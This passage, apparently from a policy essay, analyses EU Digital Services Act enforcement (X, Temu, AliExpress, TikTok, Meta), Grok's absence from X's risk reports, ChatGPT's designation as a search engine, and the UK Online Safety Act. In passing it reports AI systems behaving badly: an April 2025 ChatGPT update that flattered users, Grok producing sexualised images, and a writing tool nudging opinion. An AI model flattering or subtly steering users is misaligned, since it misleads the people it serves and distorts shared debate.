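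| TikTok | Protection of children's accounts | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Repetitive recommendations in its feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

The fine on X was the first under the Act. Regulators found that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams and manipulation (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The decision did not concern how X ranks posts, so it does little to show whether the Act can deal with harm to public debate. In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to correct the breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the American government applied to support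 them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

The decisions on Temu and AliExpress, two online marketplaces, do concern systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had also failed to examine properly how its recommender system and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products. A very high percentage of the chargers that independent testers bought on the site for the Commission failed basic safety tests. According to Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026), Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and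 not its current systems. In October the EU backed Temu's plan to fix the problems, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* covers a separate preliminary finding on Temu's measures against illegal products.

The European Commission imposed a larger fine on AliExpress for failing both to assess such risks and to reduce them (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Commission counted the Act's novelty somewhat in AliExpress's favour when it set the amount, and that AliExpress reportedly plans to appeal.

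These two decisions establish that a vague assessment can itself be an expensive breach. They also suggest that investigators could put a few hundred drafts through a writing tool and compare the results, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a copy of Grok's "Explain this post". Persuading a court that the result matters would be harder, because there is no recognised standard for how far a tool may move the average opinion on a tax, as there is for the safety of a charger.

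Of these cases, TikTok's feed is the closest to the subject of public debate. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of the same the feed recommends, and the Commission thinks this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately focused on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Li and colleagues described the same problem with AI assistants, where each reply is acceptable but a long series of them does damage. If a final decision upholds the preliminary finding, it would confirm that a company has to assess what its system does over months of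 use, not only item by item.

TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The Commission's preferred remedy is for TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. That may help a teenager who keeps getting videos about dieting, but when Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed based on users' stated wishes, it became less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The remedy could therefore reduce harm to individual users but also narrow the range of political views they see.

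The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes an earlier preliminary finding that covers features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Martin reports that, according to officials, the November case focuses on the recommender system itself and not on notifications or endless scrolling.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, some of which use AI to impersonate public figures. According to the Commission, millions of these advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, yet it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest this finding. If the Commission is right, a company can describe the same danger every year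 without doing enough about it, and the same could happen with the polishing button after the company had found its bias. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes a separate matter, in which Meta committed to making it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation.

Unsafe toys, scams and videos that deepen a teenager's depression all injure identifiable people, even if each video looks harmless on its own. These are aggregate harms, although they count as systemic risks under the law. None of the three decisions concerned harm to something people share, such as civic discourse. The Commission has therefore shown that it can enforce the duty to assess risks, but not yet that it can do so for that kind of harm.

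### The chatbot missing from X's reports

A company can also leave an entire product out of its assessment. Vergnolle found in a forthcoming study that none of the three annual systemic risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok, although X had integrated the chatbot into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk" and described the company's controls as adequate. Grok then produced the sexualised images of late 2025 and early 2026.

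Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", so its reach depends largely on what counts as related. Grok exists in three variants, and Vergnolle concludes from their legal and technical links to X that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In both cases X should have assessed it. The duty to assess a feature before launch exists because a company that never examines a product has little chance of foreseeing how people will misuse it, so it would be a weak defence for X to say that nobody foresaw this particular misuse.

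The Commission's investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, about a year after the images began to spread. She wants it to produce a clear rule that platforms cannot leave built-in systems out of their risk assessments. Such a rule would matter well beyond illegal images. Grok also produced the lean that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in "Explain this post", and X can hardly assess that lean's effect on civic discourse in a report that omits the chatbot.

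### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the Act's strictest duties to a generative AI service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI's new duties, including risk assessments, audits and access for researchers, begin in January 2027.

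The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT clearly fits when it looks things up on the web, but whether ordinary chat fits is disputed. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should now fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, fears that the Act's strongest duties won't cover emotional dependency or manipulative design. If she is right, ChatGPT's designation as a search engine misses the part of the service with the best evidence of influence, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

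One argument for wider coverage is that the designation refers to ChatGPT without separating the search feature from the rest, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out. Another, from Vermeulen and Lemoine, is that chat could count as a related system, like Grok on X. They add that OpenAI would in any case have to consider how it designs and trains its model, because this affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how reliable its answers are.

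In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it answers from its training, because people use it for the same purpose. The Act's rule for counting users fits this argument less well, since it refers to people who see "indexed" information, and a model's weights contain no index of websites in the usual sense. ChatGPT also determines automatically when to search, and it searched for about 46% of queries in 2025, according to a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. On the narrow reading, then, the same question could fall inside or outside the Act depending on whether the software runs a search, perhaps without the user noticing.

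The other obvious label for ChatGPT was online platform. Platforms have legal protection from liability for what their users post. The Next Web explains that, under this label, OpenAI might have claimed the same protection for text its own model had written. The Commission had not published the full text of the designation when that article appeared, so the exact extent of OpenAI's duties was uncertain.

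When someone pastes a draft into ChatGPT and asks for a smoother version, ChatGPT usually doesn't need to look anything up. On the narrow reading, a shift in opinion caused by that edit would therefore be excluded at the first step, even though the Act would cover the same edit if it were made with a button on LinkedIn.

The timing of risk assessments could also be a problem. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025 was live for about five days, so a yearly assessment would have missed it. The Act would have required OpenAI to assess the update before launch only if it was likely to have a critical impact on systemic risk. Slaughter and May expect these assessments to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms, because models change so often and there is little guidance.

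### Is the term too vague to enforce?

The Act lists categories of harm but does not define systemic risk, so companies and regulators must work out when a harm is systemic. Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar whose work Hacker and colleagues discuss, argues that turning such broad concepts into specific measures involves value judgements and a struggle for power among regulators, companies and campaigners. It is also unclear which system is at risk, and whether a company should examine the platform as a whole, its recommender system, its advertising or a wider network of services.

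Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act's open list of risks to the AI Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models and requires an effect on the EU's market. The open list can cover a writing tool that nobody had imagined in 2022, however old or simple its model. But it does not distinguish aggregate from collective harm, so regulators can enforce the Act for years without having to decide what counts as damage to a shared debate. A short definition of collective harm in official guidance would help, and lawmakers would not have to reopen the Act.

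Self-assessment is easier to criticize. The company that profits from a feature also decides whether to call it a risk, and X's silence about Grok suggests how badly this can go. The main reply is that only the company has the drafts, the internal tests and the engineers who understand the system, and no regulator could examine every feature of 28 services. Under the Act, the Commission can also check what companies report. It rejected Temu's assessment after gathering its own evidence, and in the TikTok case officials said they had learned enough without access to the exact algorithm. But outside checks work best when investigators already suspect a problem, so they are more likely to catch an unsafe toy than a bias nobody has noticed.

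Another criticism is that experts can model the same risk in incompatible ways. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call this the convergence problem. As Hacker and colleagues summarise their argument, neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to make everyone settle on one account. For the polishing button, an engineer who compares drafts with edits reports a shift of 2 points. Someone who uses Friedkin and Johnsen's model, with the AI's pull set as in the earlier example, gets a final shift of 3.8 points if people are easily influenced ($2 \times 1.89$) and 1.3 if they are stubborn ($2 \times 0.63$). A political scientist who looks only for changed votes may find nothing. None of them has made a mistake, so the company can choose the answer it prefers.

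Regulators do not have to decide which model is true before they act. They could require a company to report the result under each plausible assumption and explain why it chose its measures. A correction that is easy to make, such as deleting one sentence from a tool's instructions, may be reasonable under all of the models. The disagreement between the models matters much more when a correction is hard to make or restricts what people can say, and a regulator would then need better evidence.

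The last worry is political discretion. According to Hacker and colleagues, Palumbo thinks financial regulators have clearer mandates and indicators than those who apply the Act, and asks how much political discretion the Act's vague terms give, and to whom. The question is somewhat urgent because the Commission, which enforces the Act's duties for the largest services, is also a political body. The United States has imposed visa bans on European officials involved in regulating technology, and Verfassungsblog warns that such pressure could affect when the Commission acts and how severe its fines are. Vague terms could also lead to overenforcement, with officials treating lawful opinions they dislike as a threat to civic discourse.

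Companies have some protection against this because they can reply to preliminary findings and challenge decisions in court, as X is doing. In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they were not asking it to remove content. The Commission has continued to defend its decision against X, and it has also fined Temu and AliExpress for specific failings. But the Temu and AliExpress fines concerned Chinese companies and illegal products, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat an American company's influence on European politics. Verfassungsblog suggests independent oversight of such cases. Oversight would be most valuable in cases about civic discourse, where neither the Commission nor the companies are neutral.

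### When a model sits inside a platform

A model inside a social network or search engine can fall under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a designated platform or search engine contains a model and meets its risk-management duties under the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that it also meets the corresponding duties under the AI Act. This presumption does not hold if someone identifies significant systemic risks in the model that the Digital Services Act does not cover. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act took a similar approach and left the first examination of such combined systems to the team that enforces the Digital Services Act.

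This spares companies from doing the same work twice, but it relies on the platform's assessment covering the model. X's reports did not mention Grok. They would therefore have given the presumption no support, and the exception would not have helped until someone had identified the risk by other means.

Hacker and colleagues propose a joint assessment called a "reciprocal risk analysis". The company would examine how AI changes the platform's existing risks, reexamine the model's risks in the setting where people use it, and look for risks that arise only from the combination. For Microsoft's search engine Bing, this would mean testing the safety of the model alone, how a chatbot changes the way people find information, and how far the search engine spreads the model's errors.

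The proposal suits the polishing button because each law covers only part of the problem. The AI Act covers how a model's faults pass down to the products built on it, while the Digital Services Act covers how harm spreads among a platform's users. The model's developer could measure the 2-point shift but would not know who reads the posts. The platform could estimate how many people see edited posts but may never have tested the model. Combining both sets of results in one assessment would at least give the company the numbers it needs to estimate whether the push might grow. The assessment would still omit private email and independent apps that run on the same model, so a regulator concerned about correlated failure would have to collect results from the developer across all its customers.

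### Britain's narrower law

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires companies to assess risks, but it focuses on illegal content and content harmful to children. Its regulator, Ofcom, is independent of the government in its daily work, which partly eases the worry about political enforcement. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act's basic duties apply to small services as well as large ones.

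The British law, however, does much less about damage to public debate. It defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", which happens to individual people, and it imposes no general duty to assess effects on civic discourse. Parliament also dropped a plan to regulate content that is legal but harmful to adults. The narrower scope gives officials less room to interfere with lawful opinions and gives companies a clearer idea of what to look for. But a company could probably offer a button that moved every adult's post 2 points in the same direction without breaching any of the Act's main duties, whether ten thousand people used it or fifty million.
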